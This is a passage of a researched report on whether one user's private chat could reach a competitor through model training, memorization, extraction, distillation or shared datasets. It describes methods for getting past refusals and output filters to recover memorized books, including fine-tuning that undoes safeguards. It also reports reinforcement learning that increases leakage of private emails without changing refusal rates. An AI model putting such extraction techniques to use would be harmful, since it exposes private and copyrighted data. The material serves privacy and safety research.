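How much of the model's skill can be credited to Marta also depends on how broadly one defines her method. Adding a powder in stages is a common precaution, but cooling this resin to a particular point and then splitting the dose may be Halden's own discovery. The broader the definition, the more documents in the training data describe the method, and the less of the skill can be credited to her. A provider could in principle run the comparison, but one conversation would probably affect advice about a different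 product so little that only a very large number of training runs could separate the effect from chance.

Marta's chat might also matter only in combination with many others. Suppose the provider trains on conversations from Marta and 399 other coating chemists, and the share of formulation problems that its model solves rises from 60% to 70%. The earlier definition still applies, with *x* now the whole group of chats and *M* the share of problems solved. If all 400 chemists contributed equally and their contributions added up, Marta's would be 0.025 percentage points.

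The effects of individual chats may not add up to the effect of all 400, though. If every useful lesson appears in several of the chats, removing any one chat changes nothing, while removing all of them lowers the score by the full ten points. The provider could then truthfully tell each chemist that her own chat had made no difference, even though the chats together had raised the score.

Specifying a collective effect takes some judgment, because someone has to choose the group and the skill. But a provider can test it more easily than the effect of one chat. The training data with and without the group's chats differ by a large block, so a few runs may be enough to show a difference. In a related case, OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery partly to users' ratings. Users can notice that a new version behaves differently, but they can't tell which data caused the change.

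### When the model works out the answer without the text

The rival chemist could have received the same answer from a model that had never trained on Marta's chat. A capable model might conclude from the public literature on resins and powders that the powder should go in at a little over 60 °C and in two steps. The answer would then be correct and match her secret, even though her text was not a member of the training set and had no influence on the output.

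How much a match proves depends on how easily it could have happened another way. Suppose a chemist without the recipe would try whole-number temperatures from 50 to 80 °C and waits of 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes, all equally likely. That gives 124 combinations, so a single guess has a 0.8% chance of hitting Marta's. A match would be suspicious if she asked only once, but if she asked 200 times, she should expect one or two matches by luck.

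In practice the combinations won't be equally likely. If chemistry favours 62 °C, a competent stranger will guess it more often than one time in 31. A secret with good reasons behind it is therefore harder to trace, because other people can work it out independently. Nobody can work out an API key by reasoning, so a single match is close to conclusive.

Hayes and colleagues tested how often a model matches longer texts by chance. They compared emails in the training data of Pythia 2.8B with emails from another collection that the model had not seen. For each set, they counted the emails that the model had at least a 10% chance of completing correctly within a given number of attempts. For the unseen emails, the share stayed at practically zero until the number of attempts passed 50,000. So a model is very unlikely to produce fifty tokens of an unseen email by chance, but it could easily produce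 a temperature and a waiting time.

Even a long match doesn't prove that a model trained on an exact copy of the passage. Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch and, for each one, collected training passages whose last 25 tokens it could complete from the first 25. After they deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again, the new models still completed about 40% of them. Some of these passages had survived as near-copies or in shorter overlapping pieces, and others followed patterns, such as counting, that a model could continue without having seen them. When the researchers also deleted approximate matches, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on the open model OLMo-2-1B and found that the passages the original model could complete were often software licences and other boilerplate.

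Liu and colleagues therefore use the term "extraction" only when someone has both obtained the text from the model and shown that it was in the training data. Marta might manage the first on her own, but she would normally need the provider's records for the second.

### Whether courts think the weights contain a work

Judges in copyright cases have had to decide whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work the model trained on. In November 2025, two courts reached different answers within a week of each other.

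The collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songwriters. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot repeated large parts of them word for word in reply to simple requests. The court largely agreed on 11 November and upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, it found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models and that this was a reproduction under copyright law.

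ChatGPT could produce the lyrics without internet access, as MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* explains, so it was not looking them up. It often assigned the memorized tokens probabilities close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law that lets developers copy works to analyse them. The court held that the exception does not cover copies that remain in the finished model.

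Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the evidence concerned what ChatGPT could be induced to output, and that the court had to assume what this revealed about the weights. The inference from output to weights seems sound for song lyrics, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a whole verse by chance. It would be much weaker for a recipe with two round numbers. OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

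The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images withdrew its claim about training during the trial because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy". According to Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, Getty did not argue that the weights included any of its photographs. It argued that the model was an infringing copy if making the weights would have infringed its copyright had this happened in the UK. This is close to arguing that membership in the training data alone makes the model a copy.

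On 4 November the High Court rejected the argument, holding that an infringing copy must actually be a copy. According to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the weights had never, on the evidence, contained or stored a copy.

*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes the Munich and London findings as opposites. The results are opposite, but the judges had different evidence. In Munich the outputs matched the works, while in London nobody argued that the weights held a reproduction. It is technically possible for one model to contain nine song lyrics and for another to contain none of Getty's photographs.

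The London judge has allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose program generates songs. Conventus Law reports that GEMA entered only lyrics, a title and a style, and the program returned recognisable versions of six well-known compositions. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on recordings of them. The court held that a model can contain a work without holding an exact copy. It compared such a model to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound but keeps what people can hear.

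GEMA had entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the results. The court replied that repeating an identical prompt does not steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same. The probability of a match on each attempt, *p*, does stay the same, but increasing the number of attempts, *n*, makes it more likely that at least one will match by chance. For a whole melody, that chance is still negligible after 176 attempts. Repetition would be a serious objection if Marta tried to prove her case in the same way. Suno can still appeal the ruling.

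American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorized, although they have generally rejected claims that a model infringes merely because the developer trained it on a work. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat a model as a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. Judges applying such a test would have to decide how many attempts still count as straightforward. The test would do little for Marta, since copyright protects her wording but not the temperature and waiting time her competitor wants.

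In one case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, even whether the model was trained on the disputed text is in doubt. The Hungarian publisher Like Company alleges that Google used the publisher's news articles to train its Gemini models. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended in November that it treat the questions about training as inadmissible (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026), partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had used those articles.

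## How much models retain of what they were trained on

Language models can reproduce only a small part of their training text, but researchers have recovered a few entire books from them almost word for word. Most of the evidence concerns public writing, because outsiders can compare a model's output with a published novel but not with someone else's private chat.

Early work examined GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and co-authors found software licences, code and other much-copied text in its output, as Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech recount in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). Carlini's group reported in 2022 that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text appeared more often in training, and when the tester supplies more of it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production)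 Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered gigabytes of training data from open models and got ChatGPT to emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. The longest exact passage was just over 4,000 characters.

### How much a model can hold

Researchers measure a model's capacity in bits per parameter, where a parameter is one of its weights and a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict a string only if it has stored something about that string.

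Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely possibilities. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, since 2^11 = 2,048, so specifying the whole string takes 704. A trained model reduces this to the sum of −log₂ *q* over the tokens, where *q* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If *q* is one half for every token, the string still takes 64 bits to specify, so the model has memorized the other 640.

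The models memorized small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total they memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter for simple facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels that gave about 0.8 bits per parameter. Capacity therefore depends on the material and the training. The models used to obtain the 3.6 figure had at most 20 million parameters.

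Even so, the figure gives a rough idea of scale. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. If its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, its capacity would come to 0.18 bits per token. A 3,000-token conversation's equal share would be 540 bits, enough to store about 68 typed characters.

But training doesn't divide capacity equally. Suppose it raises the probability of each token in Marta's 50-token recipe from 0.5 to 0.9. That stores log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, per token and 42 bits in all, compared with the recipe's equal share of 9 bits. Someone who gave the model the text preceding the recipe would then get the exact recipe about once in 200 attempts. The 42 bits take up the capacity of roughly 12 parameters. A random API key of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits, the capacity of 66 parameters,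 so a trillion-parameter model has ample room for either.

A model can retain a disproportionate amount of a repeated text because each appearance adjusts the weights to predict it better. The same can happen with a rare text because nothing else in the data helps predict it, so the model's error is large and the first adjustment may be large too. Later training can strengthen or erase the effect of these adjustments.

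Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. When the training set was very small, they could recover every 64-token passage by giving the model its first half. With large training sets, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for passages the models had never seen, so the remaining successes came from predictable text. This is reassuring about the average passage that appears once, but a model could still have memorized a few passages completely without noticeably changing the average.

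### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) looked for such exceptions in 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file-sharing and that several developers used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, computing at each step the probability that the model, given 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least one in a thousand.

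Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, had memorized about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, but nearly all of *1984*. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 91% of the text was in passages the model would complete at least once in a hundred attempts, and 43% was in passages it would complete at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, by an author who sued Meta, the figures were 0.38% and 0.12%. Given only the opening words, the model reproduced nearly all of the *Harry Potter* book in one continuous run.

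Most models had memorized little of most books, and models of similar size differed widely. By the one-in-a-thousand measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Tests that use short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorized. With 50-token prompts, Cooper and colleagues could recover about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, but with 800-token prompts they could recover nearly 80%.

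Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on books published after the training data ended. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), proving memorization requires this kind of comparison. In one such novel, no passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion, except the copyright notice and popular quotations. Their threshold of one in a thousand is therefore very cautious, and their figures probably understate how much the models memorized.

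### Books in commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders cannot see the probabilities they assign to each possible next word, and because they often refuse to recite text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial chatbots (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

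| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The figures can't be used to rank the models because the researchers used different settings for each and had to get past refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1. They recovered more than 94% of four books from Claude, two of them still in copyright, but most experiments yielded 10% or less of a book. Even the 4% recovered from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. The method failed at the first step, as expected, for a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.

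Commercial models have also reproduced memorized code. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems, after finding that leading models reproduced the reference solutions exactly or almost exactly.

People who aren't trying to recover training text see much less of it. Barmina and colleagues tested three models whose full training data is public, so they could check every output against it. When they prompted the models with ordinary sentences, at most 3 in 10,000 replies were copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. The rate rose to between 14 and 52 in 10,000 when they supplied the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did from real openings, but most of it was licences, code and templates. A competitor is therefore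 unlikely to come across Marta's exact words by accident, though the study did not test for paraphrases.

### What refusals and output filters hide

Providers train their models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Some also use an output filter, separate software that blocks a reply if it matches protected material too closely. In Ahmed and colleagues' early runs, Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to documentation about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted works.

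A filter acts only after the model has generated the text. A model that produces Marta's recipe once in 200 attempts will do so just as often with a filter, but the user won't see the result. The recipe is still in the weights, and it could reappear if the provider changes the filter or uses the same model in a product without one.

Training a model to refuse changes its weights but may leave the memorized text intact. GPT-4.1 stopped reciting *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues found that it could refuse a request and later comply with an identical one, and that starting from other chapters could reveal more text. They concluded that a refusal shows only that their method failed to extract more text.

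Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, and the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. The models must have memorized these books before fine-tuning, and safeguards had only kept them from reproducing the text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) also stresses the difference between memorizing text and reproducing it, and notes that researchers had already used fine-tuning to recover *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

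Filters also work better for famous books than for private chats. To recognise Marta's recipe, a filter would need the provider to keep a copy of it, or at least a fingerprint computed from it. Even then, a paraphrase would probably get through. API keys are easier to catch because many have a standard format that a filter can recognise without a copy of the key.

### Repetition, model size and timing

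Popular books are an extreme case, since the web contains many copies and quotations of them. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of repetition directly by training pairs of models on the same data, with extra texts added for one model in each pair. These included book passages, invented biographies, test questions and chat dialogues. The researchers randomly chose how often each text appeared, from zero to 256 times. The main models had one billion or eight billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

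The models retained more of a text when they were trained on more copies of it, and the larger models needed fewer copies. For some sets of test questions, a single copy was enough to raise the larger model's accuracy. After four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the larger model gave it a measurably higher probability, but differences in exact reproduction began to show only at 16 copies. After 16 copies of a biography, the larger model could fill in missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy, provided the tester already knew most of the rest.

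The same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies among 100 billion tokens would correspond to 3,200 among 20 trillion. That probably overstates how many copies a commercial model would need, because commercial models are much larger than the models tested, and larger models memorize more readily. Still, it suggests that a chat appearing once in pretraining is far from the conditions under which these models recited text.

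Wei and colleagues also found that timing mattered. When they inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, the model retained more than when they spread the same texts throughout training. This pattern is less reassuring for users, because providers are most likely to use conversations in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come after pretraining.

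Early memorization doesn't always fade, however. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that the Pythia models memorized a large part of what they retained very early in pretraining. Seeing more copies of a text seems to keep a model from forgetting it, but the models also memorized some texts that appeared only a few times. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that large models can memorize a random sequence after seeing it once. Training on such sequences made the models quicker to memorize new ones, so the result may overstate how easily models memorize ordinary text. Even so, it rules out a general assurance that models can't memorize text they see only once.

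Barmina and colleagues report more typical rates. Given the opening of a training text, the models reproduced the next 50 tokens for fewer than 1% of texts that appeared once in the training data, but for nearly half of those that appeared ten or more times. The second result is based on only 26 texts.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text from the training data, is therefore one of the most useful precautions a provider can take. It also matters for private material, because a coding agent may read the same configuration file in fifty sessions and put the same API key into fifty logs. Removing 49 of those copies should make the key much harder to recover. But deduplication normally leaves one copy, so it doesn't help with text that appeared only once, as Marta's recipe may have.

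Rewritten versions of her recipe could also escape deduplication. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies and could still recover the personal details. When a biography had appeared many times and the prompt gave only the name, the larger model recalled the details better after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. It seems to have learned the facts more flexibly from varied wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that models very often learned facts from documents they could not reproduce word for word. A provider that turns a chat into varied synthetic exercises may reduce exact copying but make the content easier to retrieve.

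### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A single conversation makes up a much larger share of a fine-tuning dataset than of a pretraining dataset. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2, an open model whose developer publishes its training data, contains about 1.3 billion tokens. A 3,000-token chat would be about one part in 430,000 of that data, compared with one part in 6.7 billion of a 20-trillion-token pretraining dataset. Developers may also train on a fine-tuning dataset several times.

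Fine-tuning can make a model memorize what a user typed even when the error is computed only on the answer. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models also memorized personal details that appeared only in the inputs. The tested countermeasures reduced this memorization but did not eliminate it.

*Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) tested data closer to a provider's chat logs. It fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 customer-service dialogues, then hid details such as a customer's price range or preferred food and had the model choose the missing value from a list. The model often chose correctly, but did so less often after training on synthetic dialogues that kept the steps of the service and left out the customers' details. The test shows that the model retained traces of the dialogues,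 but it provides little evidence of whether a stranger could recover them, because choosing from a list is much easier than producing a secret unprompted.

How much a model retains also depends on the fine-tuning method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models fine-tuned with LoRA copied almost nothing from the new data, far less than when all their weights were adjusted. Providers rarely say which method they use to train on conversations.

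Memorization in preference training received little attention until *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), which examined models that suggest code. It identified three stages at which a programmer's code could enter a model: initial fine-tuning, reward model training, and the reinforcement learning that follows.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered material from both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and searched its fine-tuning data for the closest match to each. Many samples differed only trivially from a training example. One repeated a mathematics question and its solution but changed some of the wrong answer choices. That pair scored about 0.70 on a standard comparison of characters, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for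 memorized text, but 0.986 on a comparison of meaning. The researchers estimate that matching characters missed at least nine-tenths of what they could recover.

They also trained a smaller model on about 930,000 of the recovered examples. It scored 60.5% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on the original data, but did much worse at following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). The recovered data therefore kept much of its value for training, even where the wording had changed.

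Barbero and colleagues got a model called Open-Reasoner-Zero to repeat some of its reinforcement learning questions word for word, even though reinforcement learning does not directly train a model to predict the question. For some questions, the probability of producing the exact text rose during this training from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. The researchers could not explain why. Their method depends on controlling hidden formatting, and providers of closed models keep that control to themselves, so the method cannot be applied directly to ChatGPT or Claude.

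Models can also memorize text they generate during reinforcement learning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that models memorized false answers they had produced in training and still retained them after another full pass through the data. A common penalty for diverging too far from the original model barely reduced the effect. If a coding model completes a customer's unusual algorithm and training rewards the result, the model might retain that code in the same way, though the study did not test this.

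Later training can also make data a model memorized earlier easier to recover, as Zhang and Mireshghallah found in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026). They took 200 employees' email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company emails, and left out any that a model could guess from the person's name. They used reinforcement learning to train three open-weight models on factual questions that contained no email addresses. After this training, they could recover 74 addresses from the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, up from 31. None of the models produced any of 100 invented addresses, so they were recalling real ones.

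DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often as before, and a short test of general knowledge showed no loss of ability. A provider that checked only refusals and general knowledge before release would have missed the change. A secret that nobody can extract from one version of a model may therefore become extractable in the next, even if the provider has not trained on it again.

### Private chats that appear only once

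None of these studies measured what a commercial model retains from a real private conversation that entered its training once. The famous books appeared many times in the training data, and the Enron emails have been public for years. The chats in Wei and colleagues' experiment came from a research dataset in which people play invented characters. After training on 64 copies of a chat, the larger model picked the right username from ten candidates 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Given the username, it picked the right character hardly more often than chance.

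A chat that appears once in pretraining is unlikely to be recovered verbatim, judging by the figure of under 1% and the effect of very large datasets. The risk is harder to estimate for a chat in a small fine-tuning set, particularly if the developer trains on it several times or generates variations of it. Outsiders could measure this on an open model by fine-tuning it on realistic chats that each appear once. Only the provider of a closed model knows how often and at what stage it used each conversation, so it would have to run the test itself or give someone else access.

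## How one user's information could reach a competitor

A competitor can benefit from what a user typed even if no model retains it, and the best-documented leaks involved no training. The text may pass through a dataset that many developers share, or through companies that handle prompts before they reach the model.

| Route | What has to happen | Best documented case | Evidence that it helps a competitor |
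|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's later model | Provider trains on the chat, the model retains it, the competitor asks the right question | Models reciting books and public emails | No confirmed case with a private chat |
| Provider as competitor | Provider trains on the chat or reads it, then works on the same problem | The Navier–Stokes dispute | Disputed |
| Distillation by a rival | The model retains the text, the rival's prompts bring it out, the rival's model learns it | 16 million exchanges with Claude | Good for skills, none for customers' secrets |
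| Public datasets and comparison sites | A site publishes chats or sends them to several developers | WildChat prompts in OLMo 2's training data | Good for groups of users |
| Shared links | User publishes a chat, a search engine or crawler collects it | ChatGPT and Grok chats in Google results | Good for exposure |
| Intermediaries | Someone breaks into, or misuses, a company between user and model | Thefts from three hosting companies in 2026 | Good for theft, but no competitor identified |
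| Staff access | A reviewer reads the chat and passes it on | Contractors reading ChatGPT prompts | Access only |
| Usage patterns | Provider studies what customers do and builds a product | Providers' own usage reports | Good for the analysis, weak for copying |

### Asking the provider's next model

In theory, Marta Lind's rival could easily get her recipe. OpenAI would train a new model on her chat, the model would retain the recipe, and he would ask it about films that crack. Researchers have shown that models can retain text from famous books and old corporate emails, but there is no confirmed public case of a commercial model revealing one customer's private chat to another.

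Unlike a researcher testing for memorization, the rival can't recognise the right answer when he sees it. Suppose he asks the model 200 times for a temperature between 50 and 80 °C, and it gives 62 °C in 8% of its answers and spreads the rest evenly over the other 30 whole numbers. He would see 62 °C about 16 times and each of the others about six times, so he would probably try 62 °C first. That would save him some experiments, but he would still have to mix the resin and wait for the film to dry to test it.

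Even a weak trace of a user's information in a model can help a competitor who can check the model's answers quickly. Software can test a program in seconds, and it can check a proof written in a formal language. Suppose training on a user's half-finished proof raises the chance that a model finds the crucial step from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000. Someone who makes a thousand attempts would then have a 63% chance of finding it, instead of 10%. Because attempts can be checked this way, an unfinished proof may be more exposed than a recipe, even though it's harder for a model to recite.

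### When the provider is the competitor

A provider that works on the same problem as its customer faces fewer obstacles to obtaining the customer's information than an outside rival does. It can use unreleased models, run them without usage limits or output filters, and read the probabilities they assign to each token. It also holds the chat logs, so in principle it could read the customer's conversations directly instead of extracting them from a trained model.

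The best-known dispute of this kind is over the Navier–Stokes problem. Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, says OpenAI used roughly 10,000 AI agents. With that many attempts, even a tiny improvement in the model could matter. But OpenAI denies that a mathematician's prompts had any influence, and most of the public evidence on this route is what the provider chooses to disclose.

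### When a rival company distills the model

A company that never sees Marta's chat could still get something from it through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

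The three companies wanted Claude's skills. MiniMax focused on coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that Claude could serve as a reward model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

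Anthropic competes with all three companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, described the accusation as part of a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Still, Anthropic's account is detailed enough to make distillation on this scale credible. Nothing in it suggests that the three companies obtained other customers' information.

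Distillation passes on skills much better than secrets because skills appear in many more of the answers. Millions of coding transcripts show how Claude plans a task and checks its work, whereas Marta's recipe would come up only if someone asked about cracking films. Suppose one in 100,000 of the 16 million prompts asked about this, and a model trained on her chat gave both her figures in 5% of its answers to those prompts. The rival company would collect 160 answers, about eight of which would contain the recipe. A new model that learned perfectly from all 160 would give her figures only 5% of the time when asked about cracking films, and a real one would probably give them less often.

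The loss is smaller if the rival can pick out the correct answers before training, as it can in programming. It is also smaller if the rival can make the model repeat its training data in bulk. Barbero and colleagues did this with OLMo 2, but their method doesn't work directly on closed models.

Most competitors would find it simpler to question the original model than to distill it. Distillation would help them mainly if the original model refused to answer or a filter blocked its reply, because the copy doesn't come with the original's output filter. Distillation also creates a model that the original provider can't correct or withdraw.

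### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer things the training text never mentions, which Cloud and co-authors (2025) called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose cats.

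If a trade secret could pass between models this way, searching the outputs for "62 °C" would not stop it. But Cloud and co-authors found that preferences passed only between models built on the same base model. A preference for owls, for example, did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A short calculation shows why the base matters. Let *d* be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *Jd*. If a student starts from the original weights and takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between that move and the teacher's change is a positive multiple of

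*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and the guarantee disappears.

Later experiments mostly support the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions, and found no transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that a shared base makes a large difference but is not strictly necessary. It compared students of a teacher biased towards an animal with control students of an unbiased one. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of the students favoured the animal more than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two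 differed in starting weights and training data order, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model that named wolves 50% of the time when the test began with the same standing instructions as its training. Without those instructions, it named wolves 13% of the time, compared with 9% before training. They found no transfer when they adjusted all the student's weights instead of a small added set, but Tang and colleagues did find transfer with that method in a smaller model.

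A skill is closer to a trade secret than a fondness for wolves is, and *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills can pass between models with the same base. A teacher model that had learned to count letters in a text answered unrelated questions. A student model trained on those answers improved its counting accuracy from 27% to 60%, compared with the teacher's 95%.

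They also trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary rule that no model could have seen before. The teacher needed 50,000 examples, after which it explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. Its student explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula, but the student had to be trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained on ordinary text from the same teacher learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the rule.

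Marta's figures are more like the arbitrary rule than like counting letters, and the model would have only one chat to learn them from. So a company that trains its own base model and collects ordinary text from Claude is very unlikely to pick up her recipe from answers about something else. The effect could matter more within a single provider. If it trains a new version on an older version's outputs, and both start from the same base model, the new version could inherit tendencies from chats that are no longer in its training data.

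### Chats that several developers can use

Some conversations reach other developers directly, through published datasets. In 2024 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities published WildChat, about a million conversations from people who let the researchers collect their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from 2023, contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected through a public demonstration site and Chatbot Arena. Users of these services had agreed to the collection, but people don't always keep that in mind while they work. A later study found personal details in WildChat conversations where one might not expect them, such as requests to translate text or edit code.

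The Allen Institute fine-tuned OLMo 2 on data that included WildChat prompts, which people had typed into an OpenAI model. This is about as clear as evidence for any training route gets, because the institute published its data. But a competitor wouldn't need OLMo 2 to benefit, since anyone can download the prompts and search them.

Chatbot Arena also sends text to developers. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the same prompt can therefore go to two providers. They estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. If Marta had tried her question there, two of the largest AI companies might have received the recipe within seconds.

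To test how much such data helps a model, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model from the Canadian developer Cohere. Conversations from Arena made up 0%, 30% and 70% of their training data. The rest came from Cohere's own fine-tuning data, and all three versions trained for the same number of steps. Another model then compared each version's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

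| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena prompts | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on users' conversations more than doubled the win rate on similar prompts but did not improve general knowledge. Part of the benefit may come from repetition, since 7.3% of December 2024 prompts were repeated word for word in January 2025.

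Most of the paper's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. Arena's organizers replied that the gain appeared on a fixed set of questions marked by a model, not in people's votes on the site. That is a fair objection to the paper's argument about rankings, but it matters less here because the experiment still shows that one company can improve its model with what other companies' users typed. The experiment measures the combined effect of many thousands of conversations, so it can't show that any one user's idea made a difference.

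Singh and colleagues add that a developer can benefit from users' prompts without training on them. It can study which subjects come up and adjust its training data to match, or use a small sample of the prompts to generate synthetic data.

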